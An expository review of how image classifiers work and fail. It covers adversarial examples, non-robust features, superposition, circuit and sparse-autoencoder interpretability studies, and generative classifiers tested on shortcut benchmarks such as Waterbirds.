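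A new network learns nothing about ordinary photographs from alterations that fool only one network. The third row also complicates the original claim, because the new network in that version followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. Networks therefore do not always rely more on the hidden patterns.

Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features, in which a classifier had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture. Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and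 would remain after the bugs were fixed.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, but only 11.3% and 7.8% with alterations of Nakkiran's kind (bugs). When they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, the classifier still gave the false label to 95.1% of the ordinary ones but only 3.9% of those with bugs, most of which it now labelled correctly. By the loosest of their thresholds, bugs made up 39.6% of successful adversarial examples when each pixel could change by 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. So when alterations are large enough to change the hidden features, they work mainly through those features.

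### Do the patterns hold up elsewhere?

All of these tests used networks that learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of training. They built training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the label, and others in which only robust ones did. They then trained networks to restore hidden patches, to remove noise, or to match two versions of the same picture, and added a simple classifier to each. Their measure is a ratio:

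relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the chosen features / accuracy after training on ordinary pictures

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 with every kind of training, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network was trained on labels and 0.141 when it was trained to remove noise. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

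The numbers are persuasive, but the conclusion goes too far. A network trained to restore a missing patch lowers its penalty mainly by getting the visible content right, and in these training sets the visible content was unrelated to the label. Such a network might fail to learn a faint pattern even if it appeared in every dolphin image. The result shows that hidden patterns matter mostly for networks trained to predict labels. The relabelling experiment tested whether ordinary photographs contain these patterns, and this result does not show that they are absent.

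Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation. A network can store more features than it has units by overlapping them, which is called superposition. Each overlap is small, but their effects add up. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the dolphin feature by 0.1, and an alteration raises each of them by 0.2, the dolphin feature rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. On this account, the picture needn't contain any hidden dolphin pattern, and new networks learn from altered pictures because the alteration is a mixture of many useful features.

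In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features made a network easier to fool, and that training it on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. For a ResNet-18, they could show only the second effect, using an indirect measure, because nobody has a way to adjust the overlap in a real network. Their account presumably also requires separate networks to overlap their features in similar ways, since otherwise one network could not learn so much from another's altered pictures. The account is a serious possibility, but there is little evidence from real classifiers so far.

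Hidden patterns also turn up in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets. The new networks scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers used only random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from the leaks that Goh described.

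In their other, more useful comparison, they trained networks on adversarial examples with the correct labels, which makes non-robust features unreliable and pushes the network towards robust ones. This method, called adversarial training, barely changed the configural shape score in the anagram test. They then tested the networks on clean images and on images with blur, noise and similar damage.

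| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Hidden features seem to add 10 to 12 points here on clean images and to subtract much more than that on damaged ones. The pneumonia set was the exception among the five. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network on damaged images; doing so might have narrowed the gap.

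Fine detail may sometimes mislead a network on unaltered photographs as well. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of those 2,140 pictures, the ordinary network then got 31.8% of them right. They conclude that the detail had been misleading it.

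Some of that recovery would happen anyway. The researchers chose pictures that the network got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and any change could only raise it. Trimming 2% off the edges moved about a third of the pictures out of the group, but nearly as many new ones moved in, as one would expect if many of these pictures were close calls that any small change could reverse. Fine detail also rarely misled the network on its own. When the researchers transferred it to another picture, the network repeated the wrong label only 0.17% of the time.

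### Small changes that sway people

The line between what people can and can't see is less sharp than the word "imperceptible" suggests. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which altered pictures misled people who had limited time to look. For example, people often mistook a slightly altered picture of a cat for a dog. In a 2019 experiment, people looked at pictures that seemed meaningless and guessed which label a computer had given them, and they did better than chance for most of the pictures. So people can pick up some of what a network responds to, even when they would never use that label themselves.

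*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who altered pictures in ways that changed the answers of adversarially trained networks. The same alterations changed what people saw when the pictures were shown for up to 0.8 seconds. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people.

These changes measured up to 30 in the experiment's units, well below the typical difference of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. But they were much larger than the alterations that Ilyas and colleagues made to CIFAR-10 pictures. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 30 comes to about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with about 2 for the CIFAR-10 alterations. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training leaves a network with features closer to the ones people use, so that whatever fools the network tends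 to fool people too. It doesn't show that people use the same hidden patterns as ordinary networks.

### Shallow, or a different grasp of the same thing?

Suppose a network recognises dolphins by a fine pattern in their skin that predicts "dolphin" very reliably but that no person has ever noticed. People's failure to see the pattern is a poor reason to call the network shallow. Buckner points out that many birds have an extra type of colour receptor. Plumage that looks drab to a person can look vivid to another bird, and the colours are a real property of the feathers.

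The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the underlying puzzle. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far fits both "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green", yet everyone expects the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of which properties are natural, because keeping track of them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner notes that this gives people some reason to trust their own sense of similarity, but no reason to think other patterns are unreliable.

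*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) calls the more optimistic possibility an "Actually Smart Hans". The original Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people around it, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed through subtle cues that don't hold beyond their own data. An Actually Smart Hans would succeed through features that do hold, but that people can't recognise and have no concept for. Boge is concerned with science, where a network might predict the shape of a protein without helping anyone understand it. The problem would then lie with human understanding, and the network may have found something true.

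A hidden pattern could also be what Buckner calls an artefact, which falls between a real property and noise. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of where the light is coming from, but the lens produces it and nothing in the scene looks like it. A hidden pattern in dolphin pictures might come from the dolphins' skin, from the cameras that people take on boats, or from the way a network processes edges. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish these sources because its test pictures come from the same collection as its training pictures, so it can show that the pattern is a real regularity of the data but not that it is a real property of dolphins.

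Ordinary image classifiers often give a pattern that people cannot see more weight than everything a person can see. This is a better reason to call them shallow than the fact that the pattern is hidden. An adversarial example leaves a dolphin's fin, flukes and their arrangement unchanged, so a network that had learned the body plan should hardly change its answer. A network that gives too much weight to even a pattern in the dolphin's skin has therefore not learned the principle of a dolphin. One could object that paint might fool a bird in the same way, and nobody would call the bird's recognition shallow for that. But the objection works only if the bird relies on plumage alone, because an animal that also used size, outline and song would have good reason to doubt one odd patch of colour.

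Buckner suggests two ways to separate real properties from artefacts. One is to check whether the same feature appears under very different methods. So far, the patterns carry over between network designs but poorly between kinds of training. The other is to alter the supposed feature and see what else changes. A simpler test would be to photograph the same dolphins with several makes of camera. If the hidden patterns belong to the animals, a network that had learned only those patterns from one camera's pictures should still recognise dolphins in another's. Mouton and colleagues call for a similar check on medical images from independent sources.

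## What is found inside a trained classifier

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a picture and recorded how the network's answer changed. Anyone with a copy of a network can also look up its weights and record how each unit responds to any picture, but it is hard to make sense of millions of numbers.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to do this for InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that was tested in the cue-conflict experiment under its other name, GoogLeNet. They spent thousands of hours studying individual units and the weights between them. They call a set of connected units a circuit.

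They were partly responding to a common belief that networks detect only texture. They point out that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". A unit that responds to dolphin skin and a unit that responds to dolphins would both be active for nearly every dolphin photograph, but the weights leading into them should look different.

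### Long curves from short ones

One early layer of InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Most of their input comes from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer.

A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simple detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. Activity at a position raises the later detector's activity if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. When the two detectors respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector is most active when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. Later detectors for other orientations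 have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. Images generated to maximise a unit's activity contain curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. Artificial curves also activate the units, and rotating a photograph shifts the activity from one unit to the next in the family. Other arguments are based on the weights leading into the units and the weights leading from them to detectors for circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set a curve detector's weights by hand, following the rule they had worked out, and it behaved much like the original.

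The last argument is especially good evidence, because a wrong account of the rule would probably have produced a detector that didn't work. But the real units also have many smaller weights that nobody has explained, so they might respond to some other, rare pattern as well.

### Dog heads facing left and right

A short curve is only local shape, which BagNet could also use. The dog-head circuit comes closer to detecting how an animal's parts are arranged.

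For three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. At each step, activity in one pathway suppresses the other. A later unit takes input from both and responds to a head facing either way.

The weights depend on position at every stage. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights from the head detector are positive only on the side where the head should be. Where the pathways merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts meet at the same point.

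Olah and colleagues note that the network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, "just looking for a jumble of them together". They were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found the more elaborate solution.

### Windows above, wheels below

The simplest example of the role of position is a car detector in a later layer, which has positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom.

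Suppose the grid had only two positions, top and bottom, and each part added either 1 or 0 to the unit's activity. A unit that just counted parts would have the same weight at both positions. The table compares it with a unit whose weights depend on position.

| Weights | Windows above wheels | Wheels above windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for either part at either position | 2 | 2 |
| 1 for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, 0 otherwise | 2 | 0 |

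Both units only add, yet the second one distinguishes two pictures made from the same parts. On the scale from surface features to principles, it detects the arrangement of parts as well as their presence, at least within the part of the picture that its grid covers.

This can be consistent with how little convolutional networks used arrangement on Baker and Elder's altered silhouettes and on the anagrams, because a network can detect arrangements on the scale of a head and still add up heads, legs and backgrounds to get the label. The silhouettes kept the head intact, so the change would not have affected a circuit that detects the arrangement of a head. InceptionV1 also averages over positions just before it computes the label, so a detected head can count for the same amount wherever it is.

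The car detector in the example gives an overturned car a score of 0, though a person would still recognize it. Nearly all cars in photographs stand on their wheels, so "windows above wheels" predicts the label well without representing a car as a solid object that can roll over. A similar detector for dolphins might fail on a dolphin diving with its flukes in the air.

### Cars stored among dogs

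In the layer after the car detector, the detector's output spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit is devoted to cars. Other units are also mixed, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The picture that activates this unit most contains whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, so the unit doesn't seem to respond to a subtle property that cats and cars share.

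This is superposition, which Gorton and Lewis proposed as an explanation for adversarial examples. A small made-up case shows how it can work. Let one unit respond to dogs facing left and another to dogs facing right, and let a car activate both:

| Picture | First unit | Second unit | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

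A later unit can detect the car by adding the two activities and subtracting 1, though no earlier unit was reserved for it. The scheme fails when two dogs face each other, because the activities then add up to the same total as for a car. It therefore works best for things that rarely appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) likewise found that, in small artificial networks with 100 features and 40 units, more of the units handled several features at once as the features became rarer.

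Superposition makes the later layers much harder to interpret, although the car detector still identifies cars by their windows and wheels. If a unit that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. Switching off a unit to test its role in recognizing dogs may also impair the recognition of cars.

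### Watching a unit and changing it

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. Photographs that activate the unit are evidence only about the first, that the unit becomes active when the concept applies. A unit could meet this condition perfectly for dolphins and still have no effect on the classifier's label.

A generated picture shows a little more, because everything in it is there to raise the unit's activity. It shows what makes the unit respond, but not how that response affects the classifier's answer. The unit's outgoing weights give some indication of this effect, since the unit can influence the answer only through them. But a large weight matters little if the unit is seldom active, and thousands of small weights can together have a larger effect.

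The direct test is to change the unit or its weights and see whether the network's answer changes as predicted. Olah and colleagues say that this makes claims about circuits falsifiable. Their essay does not report such a test for the dog heads, but they planned to edit the weights in later work. The essay therefore gives good evidence that the network contains a circuit sensitive to the arrangement of a dog's head, but weaker evidence of how much the label "beagle" depends on that circuit.

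### Separating mixed units with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate features stored in superposition. It takes the list of numbers x from one layer, turns it into a much longer list z in which most entries should be near zero, and then reconstructs the original:

z = threshold(A × x + a)

reconstruction = B × z + b

Here A and B are grids of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and the threshold replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises poor reconstruction and large entries in z. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

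In InceptionV1, the method revealed some features that earlier work had missed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit had seemed to cover, and split some mixed units into features that were easier to name. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features spread over more than one layer, and noted that understanding the whole network will take much more work.

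#### Blurring an aeroplane's wheels and deleting the wheel feature

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared two kinds of intervention on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. ConvNeXt-Tiny sorted photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage represents each picture as a seven-by-seven grid, with 768 numbers at each location. A sparse autoencoder turned each location's numbers into 8,192 features.

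Sharma picked eight easily interpreted features, including ones for rear landing gear, the windows of business jets and the struts between a biplane's wings. These names are approximate, since the landing-gear features also responded to parts of the engine or fuselage. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 places in the test pictures where it was most active and either blurred the picture there or set the feature to zero inside the network.

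The table shows the average effects. The margin is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit of any other label.

| Intervention | Drop in correct logit | Drop in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's location and its neighbours | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random location and its neighbours | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Delete the feature everywhere in the picture | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
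| Delete a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

The autoencoder had clearly located parts of the picture that matter to the classifier, but deleting the feature that marked them had little effect. A drop of 4.909 in the margin divides the odds of the correct label against its nearest rival by about 135, while a drop of 0.113 lowers them by 11%.

Sharma concludes that the evidence for a label is distributed over many features and locations. That is plausible, but blurring is a much larger intervention than deleting one feature. The blur covers up to nine of the 49 locations and destroys everything there, including features Sharma did not select, and it makes the picture unlike those the network trained on. Since even the blur left 78% of answers unchanged, deleting one feature could hardly have changed any. The random deletions are also a weak control, because a feature picked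 at random from a sparse list will usually be near zero already.

Sharma's result fits the prediction, listed in the earlier table, that removing any one cue matters little to a network that adds local cues. It would also fit a network that checks an aircraft's whole arrangement if the autoencoder had split that arrangement into dozens of overlapping features. Sharma suggests deleting groups of related features as a next step, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

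#### Where a feature is active and what it stands for

In a vision transformer, a feature can be active at one patch because of what is in other patches, since attention mixes information from the whole picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features of CLIP to the patches that caused them, which were often not the patches where the features were active. Inserting the traced patches into pictures restored a feature's activity better than inserting the patches where it had been most active. A "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose together, not just an open mouth. It evidently combines several parts, though this doesn't show that the parts must be in the right places.

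*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) adds that even when deleting a feature changes the classifier's answer, the change doesn't reveal what the feature represents. The score for "zebra" might fall whether the feature recorded the presence of stripes or how closely packed they were. The study therefore turns features up and down and reconstructs an image from the altered activations. In one case, the images that most strongly activated two features were similar, but the reconstructions showed that one feature tracked the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

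### When it is too late to take the background away

A background occupies a known part of the image, so its influence is easier to trace than that of a body plan. Wang and Lu (2026) traced this influence through a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer in *Inference Dynamics*. They used Waterbirds, which has birds pasted onto backgrounds, and UrbanCars, a similar dataset in which both the scene and an extra object can act as shortcuts.

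For each picture, they made a second version without the cue, such as the same bird without its usual water background. They kept only pairs in which this lowered the logit of the network's original answer by at least 0.5, so the network had definitely been using the cue. They then did the following:

1. They ran both versions through the network and saved the numbers at every layer.
2. At one layer, they took the numbers from the picture with water and replaced those at the background's locations with the numbers from the other version.
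3. They let the network finish its computation and recorded the logit.
4. They started again from the original numbers and did the same at every other layer.

Their score, which they call withdrawability, is the share of the background's effect that the replacement removes:

withdrawability = (logit with cue − logit after replacement) / (logit with cue − logit without cue)

Suppose the logit for "water bird" is 6 with the water and 2 without it. If a replacement in an early layer gives 2.4, the score is (6 − 2.4) / (6 − 2) = 0.9, so the replacement removes nearly all of the water's influence. If the same replacement in a late layer gives 5.4, the score is 0.15. The late layer's background locations no longer contain any trace of the water, but the logit stays close to 6.

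#### How the influence spreads

In a convolutional network, receptive fields grow from layer to layer, so the water affects the activations at the bird's edge first and those at its middle later. In a transformer, attention can carry information about the water directly to the bird's patches and the class token. Once these other positions hold enough of that information, replacing the activations at the water's positions no longer removes the water's influence on the classification.

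Wang and Lu also measured this spread. At each layer, they added up the differences between the two versions and calculated the share that lay at the background's own locations, which they call locality. In most pairs, locality fell before withdrawability did. At some layers, then, the water's traces had already spread, but replacing its original locations still removed most of its effect.

They call a cue locked in once withdrawability is 0.20 or less for three checked layers in a row. The table gives the median depth at which that run began, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

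| Pictures and network | Locality fell first | Cue became locked in | Depth where lock-in began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The transformer inevitably loses some withdrawability. Its label depends only on the class token after the last layer, and the experiment never replaces that token, so the score there has to be zero. But the loss happens earlier than this requires, at a depth of 0.57, which is around the seventh of the transformer's twelve blocks.

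The ResNet-50 result is more surprising, because that network averages over all locations before it computes the label. Replacing the numbers at the background locations in the last layer should still remove any of the background's influence that remains in those locations. In BagNet, nearly all of it would remain there, since no location outside the background depends on more than a few background pixels. Lock-in is therefore evidence that ResNet-50 does more than add up separate patches. It fits less well with Karjauv's finding that much of the evidence in ResNet-50's background locations did not come from the object, which suggests less mixing between object and background. The studies measured different things, and it would be useful to repeat Wang and Lu's experiment on the pictures Karjauv used.

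#### Spread out is not the same as inseparable

Wang and Lu use "lock-in" to mean only that changing the cue's original location no longer works, although the name suggests that the network can no longer do without the cue. The water could still be a separate feature, stored in the same few directions at every location. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced a network's reliance on the background by retraining only its last layer, long after lock-in would have occurred. The bird and the water had therefore mixed across space but could still be separated.

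The timing does matter for repairs that work on a location. Wang and Lu trained a small extra network to fill in the classifier's numbers for the background as though the cue were absent. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.4 points higher for ResNet-50 and 8.6 points higher for the transformer when the extra network acted at the best layer before lock-in rather than the best layer after it. With the layer chosen separately for each picture, worst-group accuracy averaged 93.8% over the two classifiers, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training and 89.8% after retraining the last layer. The method needs an outline of the cue even after training, so a person or program has to identify the background in each picture first.

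### Two networks that draw the same skull

Tracing a cue shows how a network works, but not whether it could have worked in a more orderly way. Comparing the network with another that gives the same answers helps us judge that. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found such a pair among networks that draw pictures.

Each network draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting the activity of any unit inside the network at every pixel also produces a picture, so the entire computation can be seen.

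One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, and a program made small random changes to the parents' networks. Nobody had set out to breed this skull. Left-right symmetry appeared first among its ancestors, then something like a face, and later the skull.

Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Its output looked identical. Inside the bred network, most units drew symmetrical patterns from early on, and different units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units drew irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull matched only at the output.

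The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it draws the two halves of one symmetrical object by separate means, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others. They call the opposite unified and factored. Freeborn's hypothesis of fractured understanding describes much the same condition.

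The trained network might look disordered only because its units were examined one at a time, if it stores orderly features as combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still varied in recognisable ways. This makes that explanation less likely, though there are far more combinations than anyone could check.

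In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a butterfly and then showed that gradient descent can do better. They trained an autoencoder to compress the main network's activity and penalised the main network whenever the compression failed. The units' patterns became much more regular, which reducing the penalty more or less requires.

A better test used a transformer learning division modulo 97. Like Freeborn's network for addition, it solved unseen problems only long after it had learned the training examples. The penalty cut the median time to solve unseen problems from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some versions, cutting the median to 33,000 steps in the best case. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any restriction that forces the activity to be simple.

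### Are classifiers fractured too?

The skulls show that two networks can produce the same picture and still be organised differently inside, so we can't infer a classifier's internal organisation from its score on 50,000 photographs either. Ordinary classifiers also learn by gradient descent towards a single goal, as the disorderly skull's network did, and Kumar and colleagues count shortcut learning among the signs that other networks are fractured.

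There are good reasons to doubt that the result fully carries over. The skull network had only one picture to reproduce, so drawing the left and right sides separately was no disadvantage. An ImageNet network is trained on over a million pictures, with dogs facing both ways and in many positions, and it has to label new ones, so reusing the same detector is an advantage. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually learn their shared symmetry, but leave the question open. The bred network also benefited from people's taste for symmetry and from a layout that evolved together with its weights. No comparable ImageNet classifier exists to show what an orderly one would look like.

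A classifier can be hard to judge by the same standard. InceptionV1, for example, detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for each direction the head faces, which resembles the fractured skull. But convolution reuses a filter at every position and never flips it, so the design all but forces the network to learn each direction separately. The network then joins the two pathways in one unit, which the disorderly skull network did not do until its output.

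Fracture would also matter differently in a classifier. The two skull networks give the same output for every possible input, so their difference shows only when somebody changes the weights. But two classifiers can label every test picture the same way and still give different labels to a new picture, such as a dolphin on a lawn.

### Chosen examples and features with names

Olah and colleagues present their general claims as deliberately speculative. They traced a few striking circuits in one network, and their evidence that other networks contain similar ones was anecdotal and limited to simple features such as curves. The later studies also selected their cases. Sharma tested eight of 8,192 features, choosing ones that looked interpretable, and Kumar and colleagues displayed the weight changes that showed each network at its best, though they published the rest. Such examples can establish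 that a kind of circuit exists, but not how much of a network works that way.

InceptionV1 is also small and old by the standards of 2026. The networks that did well on the anagrams were transformers such as SigLIP and DINOv2. Blocking attention in DINOv2 showed which layers combine information from distant patches, but not which features those layers build from it. Finding a circuit in one of these transformers that detects whether an animal's legs and tail are in the right places would be more relevant to whether classifiers learn underlying principles than finding another curve detector.

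The most serious doubt is whether networks compute with features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder will produce a list of separate features from any layer, whether or not the network uses them separately. Sharma's autoencoder reconstructed 99.8% of the variation in the activity, so it lost little information, but its 8,192 features may still not be the ones the network computes with. A larger autoencoder can also split one feature into several. If a network stores three colours and three body parts as six features, a large enough autoencoder might instead learn all nine combinations, such as "grey fin" and "black fluke".

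Some steps in a network's computation may have no name. A network might compare the width of a dolphin's trunk with the distance between two edges, and this quantity would not be obvious to someone looking at the images that produce the strongest response. A network might also respond correctly to the whole body plan through the joint effect of thousands of weights, without any one unit or feature representing it. In that case, failing to find such a feature would be weak evidence that the network had not learned the body plan.

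Finding a "fluke feature" similarly reveals little about how the network recognises flukes, because the feature might depend on splashes. Sheppard and colleagues complain that interpretability research mostly describes what networks contain without judging whether those contents are any good. Judging a fluke feature would mean moving the flukes to the dolphin's head, changing the water, and checking each time how active the feature is and how much the label still depends on it.

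## Classifiers that model how the image arises

Schölkopf and colleagues recommended generative classifiers, which learn how probable a picture is for each label instead of how probable each label is for a picture. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in 1867 that the brain may have to infer the likely causes of sensory input. For a long time the approach worked only on simple images, until image generators provided good enough models of photographs.

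Bayes' rule turns such a model into a classifier. The P(picture) in the rule is the sum, over all labels, of P(label) × P(picture | label), so it is the same for every label. If all labels are equally common, the classifier picks the label that makes the picture most probable.

### From a denoising error to a label

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, can't compute P(picture | dolphin) directly. It is a diffusion model, like the one that made the anagrams. In training, it gets a photograph mixed with random noise, along with a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use its errors to choose a label:

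1. Mix random noise into the picture.
2. Have the network estimate the noise once for each label, with that label in the caption.
3. For each label, add up the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate.
4. Repeat with other noise, both weaker and stronger, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average.

The error can stand in for the probability because diffusion training minimises a bound on it. Leaving out some weights and a small term,

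log P(picture | label) ≈ constant − average squared error

The constant is the same for every label, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving a softmax with the negative error as the logit. If the average error is 500 with "dolphin" and 502 with "whale", the odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "dolphin".

With a generator trained only on ImageNet, this method labelled 79.1% of pictures correctly using the approximation and 74.0% using the exact bound. So the version that works best doesn't use quite the probability that Bayes' rule requires.

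The method is also very slow. An ordinary classifier runs once per picture, while this one runs many times for every label. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues drop unlikely labels early and use the same noise for every label, which makes the differences between labels much steadier. Even so, Stable Diffusion took 18 seconds to classify the breed in a pet photograph and about 1,000 seconds to classify an ImageNet picture. All 50,000 validation pictures would have taken 19 months at that speed, so the team tested on only 2,000. *BiGain* (2026), which tries to make such models more efficient, also cuts ImageNet to 2,000 pictures to save computation.

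### Why the whole picture counts

In the earlier two-weight model of a shortcut, learning almost stopped once the background had made the label nearly certain. A generative model doesn't stop there, because after it has learned to predict the sea, it is still penalized for every badly predicted fin. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested this on a set of online comments by measuring how strongly each example was still changing the model. In an ordinary classifier, the examples that fit the shortcut soon had almost no effect. In the generative one, examples with and without the shortcut had similar effects throughout training.

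Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) object to this reasoning in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They point out that a label carries so few bits compared with a picture that a model can ignore it with almost no increase in its training penalty. Their model labelled only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and it assigned higher probability to blends of two photographs from different classes than to real photographs. So the training penalty forces a model to account for the fin, but barely penalises it for failing to connect the fin with the word "dolphin".

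Training a network to account for every pixel doesn't guarantee that it will attend to shape. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) trained a network to restore hidden parts of pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. Its features kept getting better for classifying ordinary pictures, but accuracy on repainted ones peaked midway through training and then declined. The researchers attribute this decline to a growing reliance on texture.

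That network never saw labels while learning to restore pictures, which may matter. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared three ways of training the same model on the online comments. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when trained to predict the label, 35.4% when trained to predict both the text and the label, and 61.4% when trained to predict the text from the label. The advantage came from modelling the data separately for each label, at least on these comments.

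### Waterbirds and four other tests

The main experiment used five data sets in which a shortcut fails or the source of the data changes. Waterbirds pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. CelebA has portraits labelled blond or not blond, with very few blond men. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth hospital for testing. FMoW has satellite pictures from different regions and periods, and CivilComments contains online comments.

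The baselines were plain training and three methods meant to counter shortcuts. One trains a deliberately biased network and makes a second network concentrate on the first one's mistakes. Another trains a network, then trains a second one on data in which the hardest examples appear more often. The third is Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining. The researchers balanced only the labels for it because they assumed the shortcut was unknown. They trained every classifier from scratch and chose its settings by its accuracy on familiar data.

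In the table, "worst" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it means accuracy at the new hospital.

| Data set | Plain, average | Plain, worst | Best of the three methods, worst | Generative, average | Generative, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
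| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the best worst-case score every time, but its margin varied a lot. On CelebA it beat simple balancing by half a point, and on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of average accuracy.

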